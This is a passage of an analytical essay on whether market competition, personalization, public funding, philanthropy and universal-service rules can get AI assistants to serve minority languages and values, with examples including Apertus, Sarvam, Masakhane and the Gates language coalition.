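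However, the proof of the condition contains a mistake. It divides what a platform can gain from the minority by the number of platforms, although a platform that switches to a model the minority prefers wins the whole minority under the game's rules. Suppose the majority's favourite model scores 0.9 with the majority and 0.6 with the minority, while another model scores 0.8 with both. These scores fit the same Γ and ρ. If the majority is 80% of users and every platform offers its favourite, the platforms share a total of 0.84. A platform that switches to the other model loses the majority but earns 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 from the minority. With five platforms, each earns 0.168 by staying, so none switches. With six, each earns only 0.14 by staying, so one switches even though the majority meets the condition.

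The number of competitors therefore matters as well as the majority's share. The table repeats the calculation for the same two models.

| Majority's weight | Total the platforms share if all serve the majority | Payoff from serving the minority alone | Platforms needed before one leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, its share by headcount | 0.78 | 0.32 | 3 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 6 |
| 88%, its share by revenue | 0.86 | 0.09 | 10 |

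Counting revenue instead of people means the market needs ten platforms, rather than three, before a poor minority can get one of its own.

Even ten may be too few in practice, because the game's platforms can offer any model at no cost, while a real company has a fixed cost to recover. The game also assumes that users know which platform suits them best. Someone who gave up on an assistant two years ago because its Hausa was poor may not notice that a competitor's Hausa is good.

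### Avoiding a price war

*Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (Kumar, 2025) adds prices, which the game leaves out. In it, two companies sell models that make two kinds of error, and customers differ in which kind they mind more. If each company does better than its rival on one kind of error, it earns more by extending that lead and less by catching up on the other kind.

Kumar's equations describe false alarms and missed cases, but they can also describe errors in two languages. Suppose customers range evenly from people who write only English to people who write only Hindi. One company gets 10% of English answers and 30% of Hindi answers wrong, and its rival gets 20% wrong in each. If the first company cuts its Hindi errors to 25%, its market share rises from 50% to 56%. But the two products become more alike, so competition forces its price down by a sixth, and its revenue falls by 7%. If it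 cuts its English errors to 5% instead, it can charge a third more and its revenue rises by 42%.

A company that is weak in Hindi may deliberately leave Hindi to a rival. The rival would still serve Hindi speakers, but they would pay more than if both companies were good at Hindi. Kumar finds that investments like these raise overall welfare but leave consumers worse off, because prices go up. The effect is probably weaker for ChatGPT, which has a free tier and charges subscribers the same whatever language they write in.

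### Adapting to each user

In both of these models, a company gives all its customers the same product. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes when a company can give different customers different products. In the paper's model, each provider decides how its assistant will behave, and each user then picks the provider whose assistant helps them most. The providers care about what users do afterward, such as which product they buy or whom they vote for, so the model fits assistants funded by advertisers or sponsors better than those funded by subscriptions.

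Their main theorem concerns providers that can behave differently towards each user, and it has two conditions. First, a provider's interests must add up user by user, so that what it wants from one person doesn't depend on what another person does. Second, each user's interests must be a weighted mixture, with no negative weights, of what different providers want from that user, and every provider in the mixture must care at least a little about that user. If both hold, every user does nearly as well in any equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned assistant that knew only what all these providers know.

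Suppose a user wants cheap, healthy meals. One provider cares only about helping people spend less, and another cares only about helping them eat well. If both gave the user bad advice, ideal advice would improve the combination of cost and health, so it would have to improve at least one of the two. The provider that cares about that one would gain by offering the ideal advice, and the user would switch to it, so bad advice can't last. No provider has to fully share the user's goals, as long as each provider's goals differ from the user's in a different way.

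The guarantee is weaker for people whom providers value little. When its conditions hold only approximately, it allows for some shortfall, part of which is divided by the weight that a provider puts on the user. If that part is 0.002 for one user, on a scale from 0 to 1, it is 0.2 for an otherwise identical user with a hundredth of the weight. Adapting to a user also costs nothing in the model, so a provider that cares only a little about the user will still do it. If adapting required a new dataset for the user's language, such a provider wouldn't pay for it.

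The result can fail completely when everyone gets the same policy. Collina and colleagues construct a case with two providers and two users, who both need a fact that only the providers know. The first provider wants user 1 to know it, but wants even more to keep it from user 2. The second provider has the same preferences with the users swapped. Suppose the first provider gains 1/3 when user 1 gets the answer right and 2/3 when user 2 gives up. It then gains 1/3 by telling everybody and 2/3 by telling nobody. Both providers therefore stay silent, and neither user learns the fact. With personalization, each provider would tell the user it wanted to inform, so both users would learn it.

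A shared policy can still work if the providers' own interests are mixtures of the users' interests and one way of answering is best for everyone, such as revealing all the facts. A shared policy can also ask users who they are and adapt to their answers. In the model, this gives people no reason to lie and takes only one turn of the conversation. But a new user with unusual preferences can make a shared policy stop working for the people who already rely on it, whereas with personalization they keep their guarantee.

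### A test with opinion surveys

Collina and colleagues checked how well their conditions fit OpinionQA, the set of American survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues used. They treated demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers, then tried to reproduce each group's answers as a mixture of the models' answers. The mixtures came much closer than the best single model, and the fit improved as the researchers added models.

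Some groups remained harder to reproduce. Very conservative people were consistently the hardest political group. The hardest religious group was Protestants in a 2017 survey on gender and health, and agnostics in a 2021 survey on the economy and democracy. The hardest income group in 2021 was people earning $100,000 or more, the opposite of what the revenue-weighting claim predicts. The error for the hardest groups was 5–20% above the average for their category. In the test of the stricter condition for shared policies, Mormons and Jews depended heavily on a few models, so they would have the most to lose if one of those models disappeared.

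The models in this test weren't competing for users, and the researchers measured average errors, while the theorem depends on the worst case. Survey answers are also easier to mix than real advice. Competition can help only if providers differ from one another. If they all give secular answers, no mixture of those answers will contain a prayer, so the second condition may fail for a devout user.

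### Memory and custom instructions

Today's assistants fall between personalized and shared policies, since all users of a product can get the same model, but the model receives different information about each of them. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions about what the assistant should know and how it should respond, such as answering in Hausa or giving advice that respects Islamic dietary rules. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the memory feature adds details from earlier chats and, depending on plan and region, from files and connected apps such as Gmail.

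Memory is far from perfect, even for paying customers. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, describes tests of whether ChatGPT follows users' preferences, such as by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. It did so 71.3% of the time, up from 55.3% in 2025, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The examples involve vegetarian food, camera equipment and a trip to Singapore, so they provide little evidence about how well memory works for people whose language or religion the model handles badly.

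Personalization seems to work best in English. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) tested how well models tailor text to particular groups of readers and social media platforms. Every model did best in English. German came second and Estonian last. However, the scoring method may have been less reliable outside English.

Memory could also entrench the habit of switching to English. If a Hausa speaker writes in English because the assistant's Hausa is poor, the chat history contains only English, and nothing in it suggests that the user would prefer Hausa. Custom instructions solve this problem for people who know about them. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) claims to be the first study of whether models adapt the language of their answers, as well as the content, to a person's background.

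Paying customers have tended to get personalization features first. In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to past chats for Plus and Pro subscribers, but excluded the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, The Decoder reported. The feature reached free users that June, according to BGR, and was off by default in the EU. In June 2026, a new memory system went first to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, with other countries and the free and Go plans due to follow in the following weeks. ChatGPT's year-in-review feature, which relies on memory, was open to free users in five rich English-speaking countries. In India it required at least the Go plan, according to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, though OpenAI was giving that plan away there.

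This pattern fits the revenue-weighting claim, and it began well before Brockman's memo about building first for people who can pay. The effect looks modest, since free users waited about two months in 2025. Revenue also can't explain why rich Europeans had to wait. Privacy law probably had more to do with that delay.

Personalization requires users to give up some privacy, which is riskiest for some of the minorities who need personalization most. A gay user in a country that criminalises homosexuality, or an atheist who shares a phone with devout relatives, takes a risk by letting an assistant remember who they are. To remove a detail from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any file or connected app that contains it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also train on remembered information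 unless the user opts out.

The provider also limits what users can change. OpenAI's Model Spec still applies regardless of a user's custom instructions. This helps prevent harm, such as harassment of a neighbour, but it can also hold users to moral rules they don't share. Asking for Hausa in an instruction doesn't improve the model's Hausa. Telling a model about a user's background can also produce stereotypes, as it did with Anthropic's early model. Personalization is therefore most promising for people with minority values who write in a language the model supports well. It does much less for speakers of languages the model has barely learned, or for people whose speech it can't recognise.

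### Regional companies and adapted models

These groups need someone to improve the model itself, but that no longer has to be the company that built it. A newcomer can adapt an open-weight model without paying the enormous cost of initial training. *BYOL* (2026) describes how to do this for languages with different amounts of digital text. Fine-tuning is enough for languages with plenty of text. A low-resource language also needs further training on text in that language. For languages with almost no digital text, the framework translates the user's question into a better-supported language and translates the answer back.

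In 2024 Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, began selling businesses voice agents in ten Indian languages, at prices from one rupee a minute. In 2025 it released Sarvam-M, which it made by further training Mistral Small, an open-weight French model, on Indian languages and other tasks. Someone who speaks only Marathi can benefit without buying a subscription, because a bank that wants to reach Marathi speakers pays for the call. At a rupee a minute, four five-minute calls a year bring in about 24 US cents per customer at 2024 exchange rates. With tens of millions of speakers, that could cover a good deal of fixed cost.

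Sarvam has also received venture capital and subsidised computing from India's government, so its existence doesn't prove that the work pays for itself. Its models also aren't clearly better for the people it serves. When researchers had models write database queries, the performance gap between English and Indian languages was about as large for Sarvam 105B as for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Sarvam may have more of an advantage in its voice products, prices and knowledge of local businesses.

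A specialist's biggest risk is that the general models catch up. Something similar happens in Wei and colleagues' example, where model 2 was the best available for type B until it was displaced by a model that was nearly as good for B and better for everyone else. If OpenAI's models can become fluent in Maltese without much apparent commercial reason, an investor might hesitate to fund a Hausa-language AI company that the next release could make redundant. Hausa speakers would be fine if that release came, but if it didn't, they would have neither a fluent general model nor the specialist that investors had been afraid to fund.

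Newcomers also have reasons to pass over small groups. Wei and colleagues propose a training method for developers entering the market that takes more data from large groups that the new model has a good chance of winning. When they tried this on image models, the new model came close to the best existing one but left users as a whole worse off. A second method, which trains the model directly to win users, beat the best existing model and made users better off, though it produced a narrower range of pictures. If a developer measured a group's size by its revenue, either method would steer it towards the customers that established companies already want.

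New companies should find it easier to serve minority values than minority languages. A model that already writes good English needs only modest fine-tuning to give religious or traditional advice, and the Community Alignment paper reports moving Llama models towards chosen values in this way. A company selling such a model would also need fewer customers to cover its costs, and could find them in every country where people use English. It would still have to persuade them to leave an assistant that is better at everything else, and many would probably rather give that assistant a custom instruction.

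## What public money, philanthropy and law add where profit does not reach

New companies need paying customers as much as old ones do, so competition does little for a group that can't repay the cost of serving it. A government or foundation can pay instead. In the earlier example of the poorer language, a $1 million grant would cover the company's first-year loss, and new users would gain far more than that. But the grant would be wasted if the next general model would have served those speakers anyway, as may have happened with Maltese.

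The table gives an example of each of the main ways to pay.

| Who pays | Example | What the money produces | Who controls it | How it reaches users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government, through universities | Apertus, Switzerland's open model | A model that anyone can download | Swiss public research institutions | Through organisations that build it into their own services |
| Government and a private donor | AI4Bharat, an Indian research lab | Speech recordings, translation models and tests | The lab, which publishes them | Through public services, and developers who use the data or tests |
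| Foundations and foreign aid | Masakhane, a network of African language researchers | Datasets, tools and tests | African researchers, within donors' priorities | Through local apps, and developers who use the data or tests |
| A technology company | Google's Project Vaani in India | Speech recordings | Google and its local partners | Through software trained on the recordings |
| Companies under a legal duty, and their customers | Accessibility rules | Features the law requires | Legislators and courts | Directly, in the products covered |

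### A public model in Switzerland

Apertus is part of a larger research programme, the Swiss AI Initiative. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the programme started with more than 10 million hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, worth about $15 million at $1.50 an hour. Switzerland's federal universities and research institutes have since added 20 million francs. François Pilet, a Swiss journalist quoted in SwissCommunity's *Switzerland offers the world a Romansh speaking AI model*, put the cost of Apertus itself at ten million francs. He called the result a "modern art performance" because the first version made glaring mistakes about Swiss landmarks.

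The model has since found users, mostly organisations rather than individuals. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports four million downloads and at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino is adopting Apertus to translate sensitive documents, and AI Singapore has adapted it for Southeast Asian languages. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it for answering citizens' questions but has not yet used it for clients because too many of its statements lacked support in the sources it was given.

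In Hakimov and colleagues' dialogue games, Apertus 1.5 averaged 16.0 across 30 languages and GPT-5.4 averaged 88.8. This version of Apertus has only 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and GPT-5.4 is presumably far larger, but size isn't the whole explanation. Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, averaged 50.3, while Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion, averaged 40.5. Apertus was weak at the games in general, scoring only 21.4 in English. Its lowest score was 2.3, in Maltese, even though it was trained on text in more than 1,800 languages.

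The project's openness explains part of the gap, because its developers leave out text whose owners have opted out of AI training. Commercial rivals may use or license that text. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

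A public developer could also choose an assistant's values differently, as the Apertus team tried to do. The team used an AI model to sort 453,235 training questions, and it classed 16% as controversial. For those questions, another AI judge scored answers against the Swiss AI Charter, 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. The team then surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the articles. On average across the articles, 97.3% of those who took a side agreed that chatbots should follow the article.

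That support is weaker than it sounds, because the articles include courtesy and preventing harm, which few people would reject, and respondents did not judge any answers. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese company's model, judged them instead. For the other 84% of questions, *Apertus* used a ready-made reward model built on Meta's Llama, which may have brought in some of the commercial developers' preferences. A Yoruba speaker who uses Apertus also gets an assistant aligned to a Swiss charter, though the team plans to let other institutions and communities help revise the charter.

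Public developers also lack the feedback that ChatGPT gets from its users. In September 2026, the Swiss privacy company Proton agreed to share feedback volunteered by users of its assistant, Lumo, with the developers of Apertus (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026). People who choose an assistant for its privacy are probably not typical of Romansh speakers, let alone Yoruba speakers.

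Free access costs money for as long as people use it. Public AI, a nonprofit that offers Apertus to anyone online, said in *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) that it had allocated more than 115,000 GPU-hours to the launch. Current AI, an international partnership, has built an experimental chatbot on Apertus called Alpha Chat, which could also bring the model to the public. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* reports that the partnership is mobilising $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI. That would be far more than Switzerland has spent, but only 1% of what OpenAI would take in over five years at its current revenue.

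### Recordings and tests in India

India has concentrated on data and tools that many developers can use. In 2022, the technology entrepreneur Nandan Nilekani and his wife Rohini gave 360 million rupees, then about $4.5 million, to AI4Bharat, a lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The lab collects data for Bhashini, the government's project to provide translation and speech tools in the country's languages.

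The first release of IndicVoices, AI4Bharat's speech dataset, had 7,348 hours of recordings from 16,237 people in 145 districts. The dataset covers all 22 of India's official languages, including Maithili and Santali, which OpenAI left out of IndQA. Its developers had transcribed less than a quarter of the recordings by then, and training speech recognition models usually requires transcripts.

It is not known whether OpenAI or Anthropic trains on this data. But AI4Bharat also led the work on MILU, the benchmark in Indian languages that Anthropic runs on its models. A public lab has therefore influenced what a leading company measures before a release. This may help Marathi speakers more than another dataset, which the company could ignore.

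Google is paying for Project Vaani, which is meant to gather more than 150,000 hours of speech from across every district in India, about 20 times as much as the first IndicVoices release. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) reports a Google executive as saying that the project reflects the need for recordings of dialects within each language. Google may well want to help people whom nobody else serves, but it also has commercial reasons to understand a billion potential users. The project is therefore poor evidence of what companies will do for groups without a growing market.

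### Masakhane and its donors

Some African languages have many speakers but much less funding. In September 2025, the Gates Foundation gave the Masakhane Research Foundation $4,998,785 over 40 months to develop language models and tools. The stated purpose is to improve access for a billion people who mainly speak African languages, according to the Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025). The grant amounts to half a cent per person, and OpenAI takes in the same total from sales in under an hour.

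Masakhane's other funders include Google's charity and the British and Canadian governments' development bodies. Its researchers had already done a lot with few resources, such as helping to create IrokoBench, a widely used set of tests in African languages.

The network's African Languages Hub also leads LINGUA Africa, a grant scheme run with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charity. Each project could apply for up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits, according to iAfrica. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that 26 of more than 800 applications succeeded, or about 3%. The winning projects cover more than 50 languages with over 500 million speakers, according to Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*. Even if all 26 got the full cash grant, the total would be $6.5 million, or 1.3 cents per speaker.

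The choice of projects doesn't follow revenue. Four of the 26 include Hausa, and one of those is devoted to its dialects. Others work on Tanzanian Sign Language and on Tjwao and Doma, two little-documented languages of southern Africa. The Women Lawyers Association of Malawi will build a tool in Chichewa to help women and girls get access to justice, work that an AI company would have little commercial reason to pay them for.

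However, donors have their own priorities. Half of the projects' titles mention health or farming, which the Gates Foundation has long funded, so a Hausa speaker who wants help with a business plan or a religious question may gain less. The projects mostly produce text, recordings and applications, and only one title mentions community feedback. They address the shortage of data for initial training much more than the shortage of Hausa speakers' judgments in post-training.

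The grants were announced only in August 2026, so there are no results yet. Voluntary funding also does not always go to poor groups. Microsoft's European counterpart to these grants, described in *LINGUA Open Call*, supports languages including Icelandic and Luxembourgish, whose speakers are among the richest in the world.

### The Gates Foundation's language commitment

On September 21, 2026, the Gates Foundation and 59 other organisations adopted the goal that, within five years, an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak languages underrepresented in today's models should be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories, as well as Masakhane, AI4Bharat, Bhashini and the World Bank. The list also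 includes the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, but not Meta.

The signatories will work in four areas:

- openly licensed language data that any developer can use
- benchmarks that track progress towards the goal
- models and applications built from the data
- safeguards for privacy, consent and communities' control of their data

The partners named no sums in the announcement or the joint text. The Gates Foundation had committed $1 billion to AI a week earlier, but that money was for health, education and farming in general. The partners will design the coalition's governance over the coming year, and a secretariat will track each partner's promises. No progress figures seem to have been published by early December, which is not surprising after ten weeks.

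The goal also doesn't define "able to use". A Hausa speaker can already type a question into ChatGPT in Hausa and get some kind of answer, so under a loose definition the signatories have met part of their goal without any new work. Five years may be too short for many languages if the answers must be as accurate and safe as English ones. The standard will depend on the benchmarks, and the companies being measured are among those designing the coalition. CODI (2026), a coalition for a multilingual internet and one of the signatories, has called on developers to test their systems in low-resource languages.

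The commitment gives some idea of how companies see the problem. In the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the signatories agree that the barrier "is no longer the technology" and that progress requires a decision. If they are right, somebody could overcome the scarcity of data by paying to collect more. But the text is meant to win support, so it may understate the technical difficulty. Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, told the Associated Press that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular".

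Anthropic had already made a more specific promise in May 2026, when it and the Gates Foundation committed $200 million over four years to health, education and economic mobility. Slashdot's *Anthropic Forms $200 Million Partnership With the Gates Foundation* quotes the company's aim of extending AI's benefits "in areas where markets alone will not". That aim supports one part of the revenue-weighting claim, that ordinary commercial incentives leave some people out, but the partnership also shows a company working against those incentives.

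The $200 million from Anthropic and the Gates Foundation includes grants, credits for using Claude and technical support, so the cash is smaller. A credit worth $100 to a clinic costs Anthropic only the computing and any lost sales. Part of the money will pay for collecting and labelling African language data. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* reports that the partners will publish this data for the whole industry. Publishing it makes each dollar more useful, but a company would rarely pay for such data on its own if its rivals could use it for free.

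### Why some communities refuse

Publishing data for everyone also lets any company profit from it, and some communities object. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language, in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition software. The New Zealand government later granted NZ$13 million over seven years for this work and for extending it to other languages.

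Te Hiku has turned down companies that wanted its data. It regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and its licence requires that any benefits go to Māori. Many older Māori were punished at school for speaking their language, or had parents who were. Their families may resent having to buy Māori-language services from a foreign company that used recordings of their relatives to build them.

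Consent is a separate problem from payment. Someone who told a story on local radio in 1995 agreed to a broadcast, not to the use of the recording to train software that can imitate their speech. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who heads Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities share datasets on their own terms, told the Associated Press that the "original sin" of many AI tools was training on language data scraped from the internet. In Stanford's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind*, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes a long history of outsiders collecting data without benefiting the people it came from. Some communities now license their data to AI developers while the contributors keep their rights, and others build their own models.

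The Gates coalition promises consent, local ownership and value returned to communities, which can conflict with its aim of openly licensed data. Most open licences let a company use the data without paying, and a community can't withdraw permission from those who already have a copy. In the joint text, the coalition calls only for "non-proprietary" data to be open, which would let a group like Te Hiku keep its recordings to itself. It is less clear how communities would get value back from a dataset that anyone can use for free.

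Refusing to share recordings also has drawbacks. Māori speakers who use ChatGPT may get worse answers in their language because the best recordings are missing, and a broadcaster or council that refuses may not speak for all of them. Refusal protects only material that is not already online. OpenAI trained Whisper on web audio that included more than 1,000 hours labelled as Māori, several times what Te Hiku had collected in its competition.

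Low expected revenue reduces a community's chance of good service and also weakens its bargaining position if it wants to be paid for recordings of its language. If a company expects to make $50,000 in profit from improving its model's Māori, it will pay no more than that for the recordings, even if they cost ten times as much to make. Public funding like New Zealand's lets a community turn down a bad offer and still get the software.

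### Universal service as a model

Governments could instead require companies to serve everyone, as they have long done with telephones. Under a universal-service duty, companies must offer affordable basic service even to people who cost more to serve than they pay, such as farmers at the end of a long line. Monopolies used to cover the loss by charging other customers more. In the United States, telephone companies now pay a share of their revenue from interstate and international calls into a fund that subsidises rural networks, poor households, schools, libraries and rural clinics.

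Applying this to AI would require defining basic service, since the quality of an assistant's Hausa can range from unintelligible to excellent. A regulator could set minimum scores for accuracy and safety in each language, though companies would then train their models to pass those tests. Accessibility rules avoid some of this difficulty because they mostly cover the interface rather than the answers.

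The American fund also shows the risk of rising charges. The rate companies pay into it rose from about 6% of the relevant revenue in 2000 to more than 36% in 2025, mainly because that revenue shrank. Companies usually pass the charge on to their customers, including poor ones who get no subsidy.

Another objection is that a duty meant to discipline large firms can protect them from smaller competitors. Suppose a regulator required every developer to create a local test like IndQA in 50 languages, at the earlier estimate of $28,000 per language. The $1.4 million total would be 0.003% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, but 14% of the revenue of a company that takes in $10 million a year. The smaller company might leave the market, even if it served some of those languages better than OpenAI did.

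A levy proportional to revenue avoids most of this problem. At 0.1%, the small company would pay $10,000 a year and OpenAI about $50 million. The regulator could then auction the subsidy for each language to whoever asked for the least money to reach the required standard, whether that was OpenAI, a regional company such as Sarvam or a university. American regulators held such an auction for rural internet service in 2018. Bidding cut the ten-year subsidy for about 700,000 homes and businesses from a maximum of $5 billion to $1.5 billion. But low bids can be unrealistic. After the next auction, in 2020, the regulators rejected two of the largest winners, LTD Broadband and Starlink, because they doubted the companies could deliver what they had promised.

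Universal service is a more promising model for minorities within rich countries, such as Welsh speakers or disabled people, than for Hausa speakers. Telephone customers in American cities subsidise farmers in their own country, but the American or European customers who provide most AI revenue have no such obligation to people in Kano, and their governments have little reason to create one. Nigeria could impose a duty itself, but a company that earns little there might withdraw instead of complying. Hausa speakers would therefore still depend largely on foreign donors, and Pollard (2026), in *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI*, reports that 26 of the 34 wealthiest countries cut their development aid last year.
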